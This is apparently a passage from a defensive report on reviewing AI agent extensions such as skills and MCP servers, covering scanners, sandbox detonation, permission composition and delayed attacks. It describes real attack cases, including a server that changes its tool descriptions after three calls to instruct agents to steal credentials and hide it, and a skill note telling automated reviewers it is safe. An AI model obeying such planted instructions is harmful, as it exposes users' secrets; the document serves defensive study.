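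Scanning can still be useful, even though Cohen proved that no checker can always give the right answer about every program. His proof does not rule out a checker that is right about nearly all the extensions people actually submit, or one that never passes a harmful program but may reject harmless ones. A marketplace could accept only extensions simple enough to analyse, though it would turn away some useful ones. Cohen suggested tolerating false alarms and some misses in order to catch a large number of viruses. He observed that any particular virus can be detected by some scheme, although some virus can get around any particular scheme. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) similarly concludes that the impossibility of perfect detection does not make the task hopeless.

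Cohen also made a less famous point that probably matters more to a reviewer. A virus uses the same system services as legitimate programs, so watching its behaviour is useful only if somebody has defined which uses are legitimate. By Cohen's definition, a compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus. Similarly, an instruction to copy files elsewhere may be theft or an ordinary backup, depending on what the user wanted. The user's wishes are not in the extension's files, so better program analysis alone cannot distinguish the two.

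### The cost of looking for hidden conditions

Even where an answer exists, finding it can take a lot of work. In *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*, Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues (2007) call random testing, which means running the program under many different conditions, "hopelessly inefficient". One of their samples, the email worm NetSky, attacked only between 6 and 9 in the morning on 26 February 2004. Even a tester who already knew that the trigger was a time in 2004 would have to set the clock to about 8,800 random hours of that year for a 95% chance of hitting the right three.

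Brumley and colleagues built MineSweeper, a system that derives test inputs from the program's own branches. It treats an input such as the current time as an unknown, records each comparison the program makes with it, and uses a mathematical solver to find values that would send the program down the other branch. It then runs the program with those values and observes the result. MineSweeper found all the known triggers in four real samples, taking 9 minutes for NetSky and between 2 and 28 minutes for the others.

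That is affordable. At the four samples' average of 15 minutes, a hundred machines could get through about 67,000 programs in a week, roughly the number of skills on ClawHub. The trouble is that some programs take far longer. Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007), in *Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis*, built a similar system that saves a snapshot whenever a program makes a decision based on outside input, and later returns to the snapshot to force the other choice. They tried it on 308 malware samples from an antivirus company:

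- 172 samples made decisions based on inputs such as the time, the network or the presence of a file.
- For 43 of those, exploring the alternatives at least tripled the amount of code that the researchers could observe.
- 42% of the samples still had unexplored paths when the time limit of 100 seconds ran out.

Each independent yes-or-no decision can double the number of paths, so twenty of them can produce over a million. At 20 seconds per path, the limit that Moser and colleagues set, one sample would take eight months. Some conditions are also too hard mathematically for the solver to handle. Brumley and colleagues accept that their search is incomplete but point out that the alternative was an analyst doing the same job by hand, often for days. A partial search can still find a trigger, and an unusually large number of branches is itself a reason to look closer.

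Both systems were built for ordinary programs, which have branches that a tool can locate and reverse. They would work reasonably well on the scripts inside a skill, but not on a condition written in prose, which the model interprets without a branch to reverse, or on a remote MCP server whose code the reviewer does not have. Searching the current version also cannot find an attack that the author adds later.

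### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

Even if a reviewer could establish that two extensions were each safe, they might not be safe together. Security researchers have known this in a different setting since at least the 1980s, when McCullough's *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988) examined what happens when two secure systems are connected.

Non-interference means, roughly, that secret inputs make no difference to what a person without clearance can observe. *Romulus, A Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) shows how a closely related property fails. In the example, a system receives secret messages and also sends them at unpredictable moments. Eventually it stops and publicly announces whether the total number of secret messages sent and received was odd or even. An outsider who hears "odd" learns nothing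 about the messages received, because the system could always have sent one more or one fewer.

Two such systems can be connected so that each receives the secret messages the other sends, and both stop counting at the same time. If nobody else sends them anything, they count the same messages, so their announcements must agree. If one announces "odd" and the other "even", the outsider knows that a secret message has come in from elsewhere, which neither system leaks on its own.

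Some combinations are still safe. Brackin and colleagues also describe a stricter property, restrictiveness, and prove that connecting two systems with this property produces a system that also has it. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that non-interference survives composition if there is no feedback from the later system to the earlier one. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, likewise found that many such guarantees fail when there is feedback. This is discouraging for agents, which routinely pass one tool's output to another and then return to the first with the result.

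*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) applies the idea to agents with a simpler model. The model lists what an agent can do, plus rules stating which abilities together make another one possible. For example, the abilities could be reading private files (*u*₁), sending data out (*u*₂) and leaking private files (*f*), which is forbidden, with the only rule being that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together give *f*. An agent with only *u*₁ or only *u*₂ can never reach *f*, but an agent with both can.

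Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new, and the example is close to common sense, but it shows what a reviewer has to check. In this model, a computer can work out everything a given set of abilities makes possible in time roughly proportional to the size of the list of rules. Any subset of a safe set is also safe, so an organisation with 30 extensions can check the full installed set instead of a billion combinations. It has to repeat the check whenever somebody adds an extension or an update brings a new ability. If an extension has an ability that nobody listed, or a rule is missing, the calculation can wrongly classify an unsafe set as safe.

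The theorem also does not predict how often real extensions combine badly. Spera found that 42.6% of 900 recorded multi-tool tasks included a step that needed several earlier results at once, but most such steps are presumably harmless, like needing both a flight and a hotel before issuing an itinerary. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) treat the theorem as an existence proof and a reason to examine installed skills as a set, and measure the frequency separately on real pairs of skills.

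### Most malware is crude

The attacker described here is unusually careful, and the evidence largely supports the objection that most malicious extensions are not built this carefully. Of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, 85 came from a single publisher, who used a template with 26 identical lines. Liu and colleagues rated only ten of the 157 as advanced. ClawHavoc's request to install malware was in plain view. The checks also take little time and hardware. Liu and colleagues processed 98,380 skills in about 72 hours on one server, and the registries removed every skill they reported.

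Simple checks are well worth running, but they are much less effective against patient attackers than they are overall. Suppose a marketplace receives 10,000 extensions, of which 100 are crudely malicious and 10 come from attackers who wait. A check that catches 90 of the crude ones and none of the others reduces the share of malicious extensions from 1.1% to 0.2%. But the chance that a given extension comes from a patient attacker stays at about 0.1%, and half of the remaining malicious extensions are now from patient attackers.

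The claim that most malware is crude is also partly circular. Liu and colleagues could confirm only skills that misbehaved within 60 seconds, and a test like that detects crude attacks far more easily than delayed ones. The true share of patient attackers could be higher than their sample suggests, though nobody has good evidence of how much higher. At least some attackers do wait, since two of the confirmed skills stayed dormant until they received a particular codeword.

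How much the limits of one clean test matter depends on what the extension can access. A quick scan and a few runs may be enough for a skill that formats text in an agent without access to private data. If an extension will read company mail for the next two years, a clean result is a reason to continue the review and to record which version passed, under what conditions, and alongside which other extensions, so that someone notices if any of these change.

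## Reading an extension before it is listed

Reading an extension's files takes the fewest resources of any review method, and it can reveal harmful code that a short test would never have activated. In a thorough reading, the reviewer checks who published the extension, scans it for known patterns, has a language model read it, compares its purpose with the access it needs, and then reads it personally. Marketplaces usually do only some of these steps.

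### What marketplaces check

ClawHub's screening is the best documented. In early February 2026, Snyk (2026) found that publishing a skill there required only a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account, with no code signing or security review. That same week, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills. VirusTotal, a Google service, scans files with more than 70 antivirus engines and also has a language-model check called Code Insight.

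ClawHub responded by adding VirusTotal and its own scan, ClawScan. Penligent, a security vendor, describes how the VirusTotal check works. ClawHub computes a fingerprint of each new skill and looks it up in VirusTotal's records. If it finds no adequate record, it uploads the skill for analysis by Code Insight. Depending on the result, ClawHub can approve the skill automatically, mark it as suspicious or block it. It rescans active skills every day. On 1 June, ClawHub also announced a partnership with NVIDIA, whose analysis tool is to run on all skills.

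The daily scan can catch malware that antivirus companies learn to recognise after ClawHub has listed it, but it does not help when a skill's files stay the same and a page they link to changes. Constantin reports that an NVIDIA scanner was among those that cleared AIR Security's test skill, so NVIDIA's tool may not catch such changes either.

Other large platforms appear to do less. Guo and colleagues describe the checks at public skill platforms, including SkillsMP, as light moderation that leaves most detection to users and outside tools.

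Scanners often disagree about which skills to flag, because they look for different things. *ClawHub Security Signals*, a study on OpenClaw's own site, compared three scanners and found that 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner, and 0.69% by all three. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 entries with a malicious verdict, which fits its strength in recognising malware files. SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions and behaviour, flagged only 14 of those 206 but 19,209 of the 25,504 entries marked suspicious. A pass from one scanner is therefore weak evidence that another would pass the same skill.

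### Five skills that got through

Unit 42 examined ClawHub between February and May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were the main checks, and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked.

| What the skill offered | What it did | What the checks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Help with the trading site TradingView (two skills) | Led to malware that steals data from Macs | A request to install a program, in a form already known from ClawHavoc |
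| Links to services such as Reddit and Spotify | Delivered the Atomic Stealer malware | Malware that another security firm, JFrog, had publicly reported in March |
| Advice on banks, brokers and crypto exchanges | Recommended products through links that earned the publisher a commission | The publisher's control over the recommendations after installation |
| Participation in launches of a cryptocurrency token | Pooled money from many users' agents so that the operator could buy first and profit | The purpose of the scheme |

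The first three skills had no delay. One of the TradingView skills passed ClawHub's automated audit, although over 300 skills in the original ClawHavoc campaign had used the same kind of request. These were ordinary failures to recognise a known attack, and better rules could fix them.

The last two are harder to detect by review. The financial adviser fetched its list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any question, so the publisher could change what agents recommended without touching the skill. A reviewer could see that the skill fetched a list but not what would be on it next month. In the token scheme, each agent made a payment that its instructions openly described, and the harm came from many agents paying at once. A reviewer examining a single installation would probably miss this, though someone who read the instructions with some knowledge of finance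 might have become suspicious.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 does not say how many skills it examined, so the five cases don't give a miss rate. Its parent company also sells protection against such skills. Still, the cases show that a marketplace's "Pass" can be wrong even about malware that is already public.

### Who published it

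Checking the publisher is quick and catches bulk uploaders. Of the 703 real malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected, 569 came from two accounts. Snyk traced more than 40 skills, all built on the same pattern, to one user. Once a reviewer confirms one bad skill, the account's other skills are an obvious place to look next.

A minimum account age mainly slows down people who create new accounts after each ban. An attacker willing to wait a month before doing harm can presumably also wait a month before publishing, and a longer minimum would shut out honest newcomers too.

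The publisher's history is weak evidence about any kind of delayed attack. The stranger who took over event-stream had earned the original author's trust, and some of ShadyPanda's browser extensions had been harmless for years. A good record makes harm less likely on average, but a patient attacker can build one, or steal or buy an account that already has one. The record also doesn't show what the extension contains, what it will fetch or how it combines with others.

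### Scanning for known patterns

A pattern-based scan looks for features common in malicious files, such as scrambled text, commands that download programs, or code that reads passwords and then sends data over the network. It is fast and consistent, and a reviewer can see which rule triggered an alarm.

In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) investigated where this approach stops working. Their scanner scores a skill on dangerous keywords, unusual statistics, the path of data through the code, odd combinations of software libraries, and differences between what the skill declares and what its code does. They tested it on 2,000 real skills that they treated as harmless and 266 malicious ones they had made, mostly by inserting attacks into real skills. At their chosen threshold, the scanner caught 62% of the malicious skills.

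| Type of attack | Samples | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data out | 28 | 93% |
| Installing a lasting backdoor | 11 | 64% |
| Prompt injection | 12 | 42% |
| Running a script from elsewhere | 29 | 28% |
| Destroying the user's files | 11 | 0% |

The categories are small, so the individual percentages are rough, but there is a clear reason why none of the destructive commands were detected. A command that deletes a user's project folder looks the same as one that clears temporary files. Most of the prompt injections also went undetected, because plain sentences contain little to flag. The ones caught contained blocks of code.

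Chen and colleagues did not test time bombs as a separate category. In principle, a pattern scan handles some of them well, because it reads dormant code as easily as active code. This is how Socket could find most of the NuGet packages' trigger dates years in advance. A scan may also detect that an extension writes to settings or scheduled jobs that will outlast the session. But it cannot read an update that does not exist yet, a page that will change later, or another extension that supplies the missing half of an attack. The poor result for scripts from elsewhere is consistent with this limit, because the harmful part of such an attack is outside the package.

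The scanner flagged 1.75% of 138,133 real skills. Chen and colleagues reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand and found mostly legitimate security tools, such as virus scanners and software for testing defences, so even the most suspicious-looking skill in a marketplace may well be legitimate. The scan covered only the main instruction files, not the scripts, so it may have missed malicious code.

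### Scanning with a language model

A language model can read the instructions and scripts together and judge what they are meant to do. Guo and colleagues' MalSkillBench is the most detailed test of how well this works. It contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 presumably harmless ones, the most downloaded on ClawHub. Of the malicious skills, 703 are real and 27 come from the test suites of existing scanners. A language model generated the other 3,214 from known attacks and real skills.

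Guo and colleagues ran 12 detectors on this collection, counting two tools twice because each works with or without a language model. Recall is the share of malicious skills that a detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A scanner from the software company Sentry had the highest F1, 88.6%, with 98.4% recall and 80.5% precision. But it also flagged 937 of the 4,000 harmless skills, or nearly one in four.

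| Detector | Attacks in code caught | Attacks in instructions caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with language model | 99.8% | 97.6% | 937 |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 74.8% | 620 |
| Cisco, with language model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 1,465 |
| Cisco, patterns only | 46.9% | 18.7% | 384 |

In Guo and colleagues' detailed results, the strongest detector caught almost all attacks made through instructions, although their abstract says it collapses on them. The other detectors' detection rates did fall on these attacks. AI-Infra-Guard and the language-model version of Cisco's detector caught only about a third of the skills that slip false or biased material into an agent's answers. Legitimate skills also contain instructions about what to write, so a detector has to judge whether an instruction serves the advertised task. All three language-model detectors used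 small, cheap models, and stronger ones may judge this better.

Some attacks split the harm between the instructions and a script within one package. The three language-model detectors caught about 99% or more of these, so reading the whole package together largely solves this problem. The test did not cover attacks split across separate extensions, which a scanner that receives one package at a time cannot detect.

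A skill's text can also mislead a model that reads it. VirusTotal describes one skill that contained a note to automated reviewers declaring the skill safe. A detector should treat any such note as suspicious, and a marketplace should not let a model's approval override a clear finding from another check.

#### How the choice of test skills changes the ranking

VirusTotal had a recall of 87.9% on the 703 real skills, which would rank it near the top, but only 21.6% on the full benchmark, which ranks it near the bottom. About 87% of the real skills lead the user to install malware, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of those. It caught only 3 of the 33 real skills that steal credentials directly.

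The figure for real skills measures how well a scanner would have done against recent attackers, most of whom were crude. The generated skills cover many more kinds of attack, including some that few people have tried, and their figure is probably more relevant to a reviewer worried about patient attackers.

VirusTotal's false alarm rate of 4 in 4,000 should also be treated with some caution. The harmless skills had all passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal, so most of the harmless skills that VirusTotal wrongly flags would have been removed before the test began.

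#### Delayed attacks in the benchmark

Each generated skill entered MalSkillBench only if its attack showed up in a sandbox run of at most 360 seconds. A skill that attacked through instructions also qualified if the agent noticed the attack and refused. A skill that waits a week, counts its uses or needs a second session would normally fail this test. Guo and colleagues do not discuss delays, but the benchmark probably under-represents delayed attacks, since generated skills make up over 80% of its malicious part.

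If the harmful code is in the package and waits to run, a detector that reads files gets nearly the same text with or without the delay, so the recall figures may roughly carry over. The benchmark also includes 238 generated skills that install something to outlast the session, and they install it immediately even if the effect comes later. But if the harm arrives in an update or from an outside page, it isn't in the package the detector reads, so the high recall figures are almost no evidence that the detector would catch those attacks.

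### Comparing purpose with access

A reviewer can also ask whether an extension's purpose justifies what it can do. A skill that formats text has no obvious need to read saved passwords or contact a server, so a reviewer can object if it does either, even without recognising any malware. Guo and colleagues conclude that a mismatch between a skill's task and its actions is usually what makes it malicious.

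The comparison is hard to automate because authors describe their skills' abilities inconsistently, even when the skills are harmless. For this reason, Chen and colleagues gave it the lowest weight of the five scores in their scanner.

*MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by tracing how data moves through a package. In one example, a troubleshooting skill asks the agent to prepare a diagnostic bundle, a settings file adds the user's cloud credentials to the bundle, and a script uploads it. Each file looks reasonable on its own, but the paper's system links the credentials to the upload. The system reached an F1 of 93% on a test set of 200 skills.

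This step is probably the most effective of the five against delayed attacks. An extension that will steal mail in six months usually needs access to mail when it is installed, or will have to request it later. If the reviewer refuses that access and the agent software can enforce the refusal, the delay does not matter. Many products still give every skill the user's full permissions, so the reviewer can refuse access only by rejecting the whole extension.

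The comparison fails when the purpose justifies the access. A mail assistant has to read mail, and the financial adviser that Unit 42 found had a plausible reason to fetch a list of products. The comparison also misses cross-tool exfiltration when each extension's access is justified.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious extensions are rare. Liu and colleagues' sandbox study confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

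- True alarms: 0.90 × 157 ≈ 141
- False alarms: 0.05 × 98,223 ≈ 4,911
- Share of alarms that are right: 141 / (141 + 4,911) ≈ 2.8%

A reviewer would clear about 35 harmless skills for every malicious one. Reviewing the 5,052 alarms at ten minutes each would take one person 21 weeks.

The count of 157 is a lower bound, but even at ESET's higher rate of about a third of one percent, only about 6% of the alarms would be correct.

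The rate of false alarms makes much more difference. The next table applies the results from MalSkillBench to the same 98,380 skills.

| Detector | True alarms | False alarms | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with language model | 154 | 23,009 | 0.7% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 136 | 15,225 | 0.9% |
| Snyk | 45 | 2,014 | 2.2% |
| VirusTotal | 34 | 98 | 26% |

The detector with the best F1 on MalSkillBench does worst under marketplace conditions, because half of the benchmark's skills are malicious and almost none of a real marketplace's are. VirusTotal has the highest share of correct alarms, but it misses 123 of the 157 malicious skills. These figures may overstate the false alarm rate, because the benchmark's harmless skills were the most downloaded ones, which probably do more than a typical skill and so look more suspicious.

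Snyk reported far better results, with a recall of 90 to 100% for its most serious alerts and no false alarms among 100 popular skills. But the high recall is unsurprising because Snyk's malicious examples came from its own scanning. By the rule of three, zero false alarms in 100 skills is also consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 3%. Guo and colleagues measured a rate of about 2% for Snyk's public scanner, perhaps with different settings.

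The strongest evidence against this pessimistic calculation comes from *MALSKILLS*. Wang and colleagues scanned 150,108 skills from seven registries, received 620 alarms and confirmed 400 of them (about 65%) by hand. The false-alarm rate was around 0.15%, compared with 5% on their test set. At 5%, they would have had to review some 7,500 false alarms. A scanner can therefore be selective enough to be practical, but nobody knows how many malicious skills theirs missed in those registries.

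The workload also depends on who is reviewing. In February, ClawHub received over 500 new skills a day. At the assumed 5% false-alarm rate, that means about 25 false alarms a day, which take roughly four hours to review, and a real attack on most days. A marketplace with staff can manage that. An organisation that wants to admit 30 extensions would expect one or two false alarms, and somebody there could read all 30 extensions.

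After clearing 35 harmless skills in a row, a reviewer may well expect the next one to be harmless too and clear it too quickly. It would make sense to sort alarms by what the extension can access as well as by the scanner's score.

To save money, Chen and colleagues suggest running a fast pattern scan on every skill, automatically blocking those with the worst results, and sending only the uncertain ones to a language model. They estimate that this would cost about a fiftieth as much as running the model on every skill. However, the model is never run on skills that the first scan misses, which in their own test included all the file-destroying ones. This may be a necessary compromise for a marketplace with a million skills, but an organisation with 30 has little reason to accept it.

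### What a person can add

Unit 42 recommends checking the publisher and reading the package's source line by line. Reading the source can help even when a package contains no malicious code. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) covers 35,878 skills submitted to the service, 6,637 of which VirusTotal classed as malicious. In 62% of the malicious skills, the harmful part was ordinary language with no malicious code, and most of the malicious skills concealed nothing. A person who read the files could have seen the instruction, even if it was worded to look routine.

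Snyk had reported in February that all 76 of its confirmed malicious skills contained malicious code, which seems to contradict this. Attackers may have changed their methods by October. The two companies may also classify the same thing differently, since a written instruction to download and run a program can count as either code or language. The 18.5% malicious share in VirusTotal's sample does not indicate the share in a marketplace, because people often submit files because they already suspect them.

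In at least 90 of the 6,637 malicious skills, the author hid the instruction from human readers, so the page on screen differed from what the agent would read. VirusTotal therefore advises reviewers to read the raw file to the end instead of the formatted page, and to strip out invisible characters before scanning. These checks take little effort.

Neither a reviewer nor a scanner can read a future update, but a reviewer can find most of the openings a later attack would use. These include instructions to fetch and follow an outside page, programs that update themselves, dependencies without a fixed version, and any request to write to the agent's memory or standing instructions.

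Refusing some of these openings outright may work better than trying to judge intent. Snyk found that 2.9% of ClawHub's skills fetched outside content and acted on it while running, compared with 21% of the confirmed malicious ones. That is roughly 116 skills in its sample of 3,984, and 16 of those 116 were malicious. If ClawHub had refused all such skills, about one refusal in seven would have been of a malicious skill, a rate several times better than that of the alarms in the 90% and 5% example. The rule would have applied whether or not the outside page was still harmless on the day of the review. It would also have refused about 100 skills with no confirmed malice, though some of their authors could presumably copy the outside content into the package and resubmit it.

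## Running an extension in a sandbox

Running an extension in a sandbox can show whether a suspicious instruction or piece of code would actually do anything, which reading it often leaves unclear. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) compared the two methods on nine deliberately vulnerable MCP servers. Running the servers exposed all nine, while reading their code exposed two. The comparison favours the sandbox, because the code reader could analyse only Python and seven of the servers used JavaScript. But it also shows a practical advantage of sandboxes, which work the same way whatever language the extension is written in.

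### From decoys to a verdict

Unlike an ordinary program, a skill needs an agent to follow its instructions, so the tester installs it in a working agent on an isolated machine. The tester puts decoys on the machine, such as fake passwords and keys, and gives the agent a task that the skill is supposed to help with. It is suspicious if the agent or a script opens a fake key that the task doesn't require, and much worse if the key then leaves the machine.

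*The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) describes a sandbox that collects four kinds of evidence: the agent's completed and blocked actions, the processes that ran and their requests to the operating system, network traffic, and file changes. It treats the agent's own account as weaker than the other records. An agent's report that it refused to send a file does not show that any file left the machine, and a file may have left even if the agent reports nothing, because the agent sees only a script's output.

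The tester then compares this evidence with what the extension claims to do. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSentry*, turn the comparison into a controlled experiment:

1. They list the files, operations and destinations that the advertised task needs. A permission that the skill requests counts only if the task needs it.
2. A model reads the package for behaviour that might go beyond this list, and writes a test for each suspicion.
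3. They prepare two copies of the test environment, one ordinary and one with an extra decoy that could set off the suspected behaviour.
4. The agent does the same task in each copy, once with the skill and once without it, which makes four runs.
5. They discard any effect that also occurs without the skill, then check whether the remaining effects were completed and whether the task required them.

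The runs without the skill are useful because an agent may look through a settings folder on its own, and testers should not attribute that to the skill.

SkillSentry returns one of three verdicts: unsafe, no verified violation, or unresolved. A skill is unresolved when a test could not reach the behaviour it was meant to check. A tool with only two verdicts would have to pass such a skill or label it unsafe without evidence.

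On the SkillTrustBench test set, SkillSentry caught 96% of malicious skills and Cisco's language-model scanner caught 97%, but SkillSentry wrongly flagged only 4% of the harmless ones, compared with 54% for Cisco's scanner. SkillSentry had no such advantage on MalSkillBench, where it caught 95% of the malicious skills and flagged 2% of the harmless ones, while Skill Vetter, a model that only reads the files, caught 99% and flagged 4%. Yet MalSkillBench should suit a sandbox, since most of its malicious skills had to attack within six minutes in a sandbox to be included.

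### Following a secret through the agent

Data can change form as it is being stolen. An agent may read a key, mention it in its working text, and pass it to a script that compresses it before sending it. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillDetonate, a detector built to follow data through such changes.

When the agent opens a sensitive file, SkillDetonate gives it a unique marker instead of the contents. If the marker later appears in the agent's text or in a command, the data must have come from that file. SkillDetonate also marks every file that a process writes after reading marked data, so it can still trace data that has been compressed or encrypted. It raises an alarm if marked data goes to an address outside an approved list, or if the skill causes writes outside approved folders or installs or runs a program from an untrusted source. When a skill writes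 new instructions for itself during the run, SkillDetonate gives them to the agent and continues recording.

SkillDetonate caught 97% of the attacks in a synthetic benchmark and flagged 2% of the harmless skills. When it did not track marked data, it caught about as many attacks but flagged 16% of the harmless skills, because many of them also touch sensitive files or use the network. It caught 87% of 622 real malicious skills from MalSkillBench. Ji and colleagues left out another 81 whose attacks they could not reproduce in a single Linux sandbox.

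SkillDetonate took 153 seconds and about 14,100 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per skill, while Cisco's scanner took 21 seconds. Cisco's scanner also caught more of the real skills in their original form, at 98.6%. Ji and colleagues would use static scanning only as a quick first filter. These results suggest that static scanning handles most current attacks well, and that a sandbox is worth the extra time and tokens mainly for the less obvious ones.

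When SkillDetonate missed a real attack, it was usually because the agent read the malicious instruction but did not carry it out. In other cases, the test lacked something the attack needed, such as an account or a server that still responded. A few skills ran past the 15-minute limit. Ji and colleagues suggest training a test agent to follow every instruction it encounters, so that a skill does not pass merely because the test model was cautious. Until such an agent exists, a tester could mark any instruction that the agent did not follow as unresolved.

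The detection rates also say almost nothing about long delays, since each skill got one session of at most 15 minutes.

### What the tester has to choose

The main published tests of skills have time limits of 60 seconds, six minutes and 15 minutes, but the second stage of SANDWORM_MODE waited at least 48 hours on developers' machines. A sandbox would have to run for four days to outlast it. A marketplace that receives 500 new skills a day, as ClawHub did in February, would need 2,000 test environments at once to run each skill that long. At 2 gigabytes of memory each, these would take about 16 large servers, which a big company could easily afford and a volunteer project probably could not. An organisation with 30 extensions could run them all on one machine.

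Moving the sandbox's clock forward is much faster than waiting for delayed code to run. It would have set off the NuGet database packages within a few queries, years before their trigger dates. But a wrong date can make certificates appear expired, so secure web connections fail, and an attack that needs the network may fail too. The tester also can't change the clock on a remote MCP server.

*The number of calls.* A tester can call an MCP server's tools directly, without a model, so a hundred calls cost very little. Testing a skill requires a model for every task, so each extra task costs about as much as the first.

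*Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) chooses tasks based on a profile of the skill and sets up the memory and local files that a hidden behaviour may depend on. This is more promising than repeating a typical request, but it takes more runs. SkillSentry needs four runs per test, so testing ten suspicions would take 40 runs, or about an hour and 45 minutes at SkillDetonate's speed. Both methods also start from the contents of the package, so they have little information to use when a plugin contains only a remote server's address.

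Sandboxes differ in how much internet access they allow. The sandbox in *The Devil Wears Markdown* blocks unknown downloaded code and any operation on a real account. SkillDetonate lets connections through and relies on its markers to protect secrets. Blocking is safer for everyone outside the test, and a blocked attempt is still evidence, but if an attack downloads its second stage, blocking stops it before the tester learns what that stage does.

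*Repeated listing of tools.* An MCP server can send different tool descriptions each time a client requests its list. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 servers on the public internet in July 2026 with a program that can request the list again after 30 seconds or after one call. Each extra listing takes one small request, so there is little reason to list the tools only once. A month later, a server appeared that changed its descriptions only after three calls.

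### Deadbugz

On the evening of 10 August 2026, one GitHub account sent 23 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject) to unrelated AI and developer-tool projects in 74 minutes. Seventeen would have added a remote MCP server to a project's settings, four would have made the agent software run a script from a hidden folder, and two asked for a listing in a directory. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), written for the security company Pillar Security, described the campaign two days later. By then, 19 requests had been closed and four were still open. No project had merged any of them through GitHub's usual procedure.

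The server offered two working tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it. It counted each client's tool calls and, after the third, sent that client different tool descriptions the next time it requested the tool list. The new descriptions contained instructions for the agent to search the user's machine for login keys and cloud credentials and to hide this from the user. The server had also declared that its tool list might change, a normal MCP feature that lets clients fetch an updated list.

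A reviewer who connected to the server and read the tool list would have found two harmless descriptions. Trying each tool once would have taken only two calls. Even after three calls, the reviewer would have had to request the list again to notice anything, because the tools still returned ordinary results.

Pillar revealed the change with a few harmless text requests, so a slightly longer test was enough. Another server could wait for more calls, so three is not a safe minimum. Reading the public source code would also have revealed the change, since it contained both the counter and the malicious text. However, the maintainers who received the 17 remote-server requests were asked to add an address, so someone would have had to find the code and check that the server was running it.

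Several records could have revealed the change, though they differ in how much they depend on the model:

| Record | What it would contain | Does the model have to obey? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions saved at approval and again later | The changed text | No |
| The client's log of tool-list refreshes | When the descriptions changed, and after which call | No |
| File activity on the machine | The agent opening keys that the task did not need | Yes |
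| Tool calls to the server alone | Three ordinary text requests | The change would not appear |

The saved descriptions are the best evidence because they show the attack even if a cautious model ignores it. A fingerprint of the approved descriptions makes it possible to check the saved ones for changes automatically. For machines that have already connected, Fogel advises preserving the client's logs before any cleanup, then checking the refreshes and what the agent did after the third call.

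Fogel names no victims, and the failed pull requests suggest the campaign had little reach, at least through that route. Deadbugz is still good evidence that attackers are using this kind of delay outside research demonstrations.

### What 157 malicious skills can estimate

Liu and colleagues applied a short sandbox test to skills from two whole catalogues, skills.rest and SkillsMP, which they collected in January 2026. They chose candidates for the test with a static scan for 14 patterns, supported by a language model that read the instructions. In the sandbox, they tried each candidate's documented uses and further requests written by a model, including unusual and hostile ones. They recorded outgoing traffic without forwarding it.

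| Stage | Skills | Share confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Selected by the static scan | 4,287 | 3.7% |
| Flagged in the sandbox | 762 | 21% |
| Confirmed by two reviewers | 157 | |

After the sandbox run, about one flagged skill in five was malicious, compared with one in 27 after the static scan, which made the reviewers' work much more productive. The other 605 flagged skills were mostly legitimate tools that do suspicious-looking things, such as password managers and security-testing programs, and reviewers still had to tell them apart from the attacks.

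The 157 skills therefore all matched a suspicious pattern, misbehaved within 60 seconds, and were judged malicious by two reviewers. The figure is probably quite accurate as a count of such skills. The paper also reports 99.6% precision, but this adds less confidence than it seems to because the test contained few difficult cases. The malicious half came from the same 157 skills, and the harmless half came from skills that the static scan had not flagged.

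The count of 157 is lower than the true number of malicious skills in the two catalogues by an unknown amount, partly because 94,093 skills matched no pattern and so never entered the main sandbox test. If one in 600 of those skills were malicious, the total would double. Liu and colleagues checked some of them when assembling 150 harmless examples, and replaced 12 because the reviewers disagreed, but this sample is too small to rule out a rate of one in 600.

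The other reason is the 4,130 candidates that Liu and colleagues tested but did not confirm. They say this group contains an unknown amount of malware that their test missed because it waits for a date, runs only on certain systems, needs a user to do something, or avoids sandboxes.

One of the paper's appendices uses the label "dormant malware" for the 93.2% of sampled candidates whose triggers did not activate. Applied to the whole unconfirmed group, that would mean about 3,850 more malicious skills, roughly 25 times the confirmed number. This is hard to believe, since the main text says only that these skills contained dormant triggers. The 605 false alarms make up about 15% of the unconfirmed group, and most of them were legitimate tools, so at least 7% of the group should be legitimate. Only 4.9% of the sample was classified as legitimate security tools, which suggests that some harmless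 tools were labeled as malware.

The study also did not cover MCP servers, and its count is out of date. Liu and colleagues repeated their collection later in 2026 and found 12.6 times as many skills.

### Zenity's detonation service

On 6 August, Zenity (2026), a company that sells security for AI agents, announced AI Total, a free service that lets reviewers run a skill in a sandbox without building one. A user submits a skill, and a live agent runs it among fake credentials and sensitive-looking files. The service records the domains contacted, the packages downloaded, the files touched and the agent's actions, then compares these with the skill's stated behavior to reach a verdict. Security researchers call this kind of run detonation, a term from older malware analysis.

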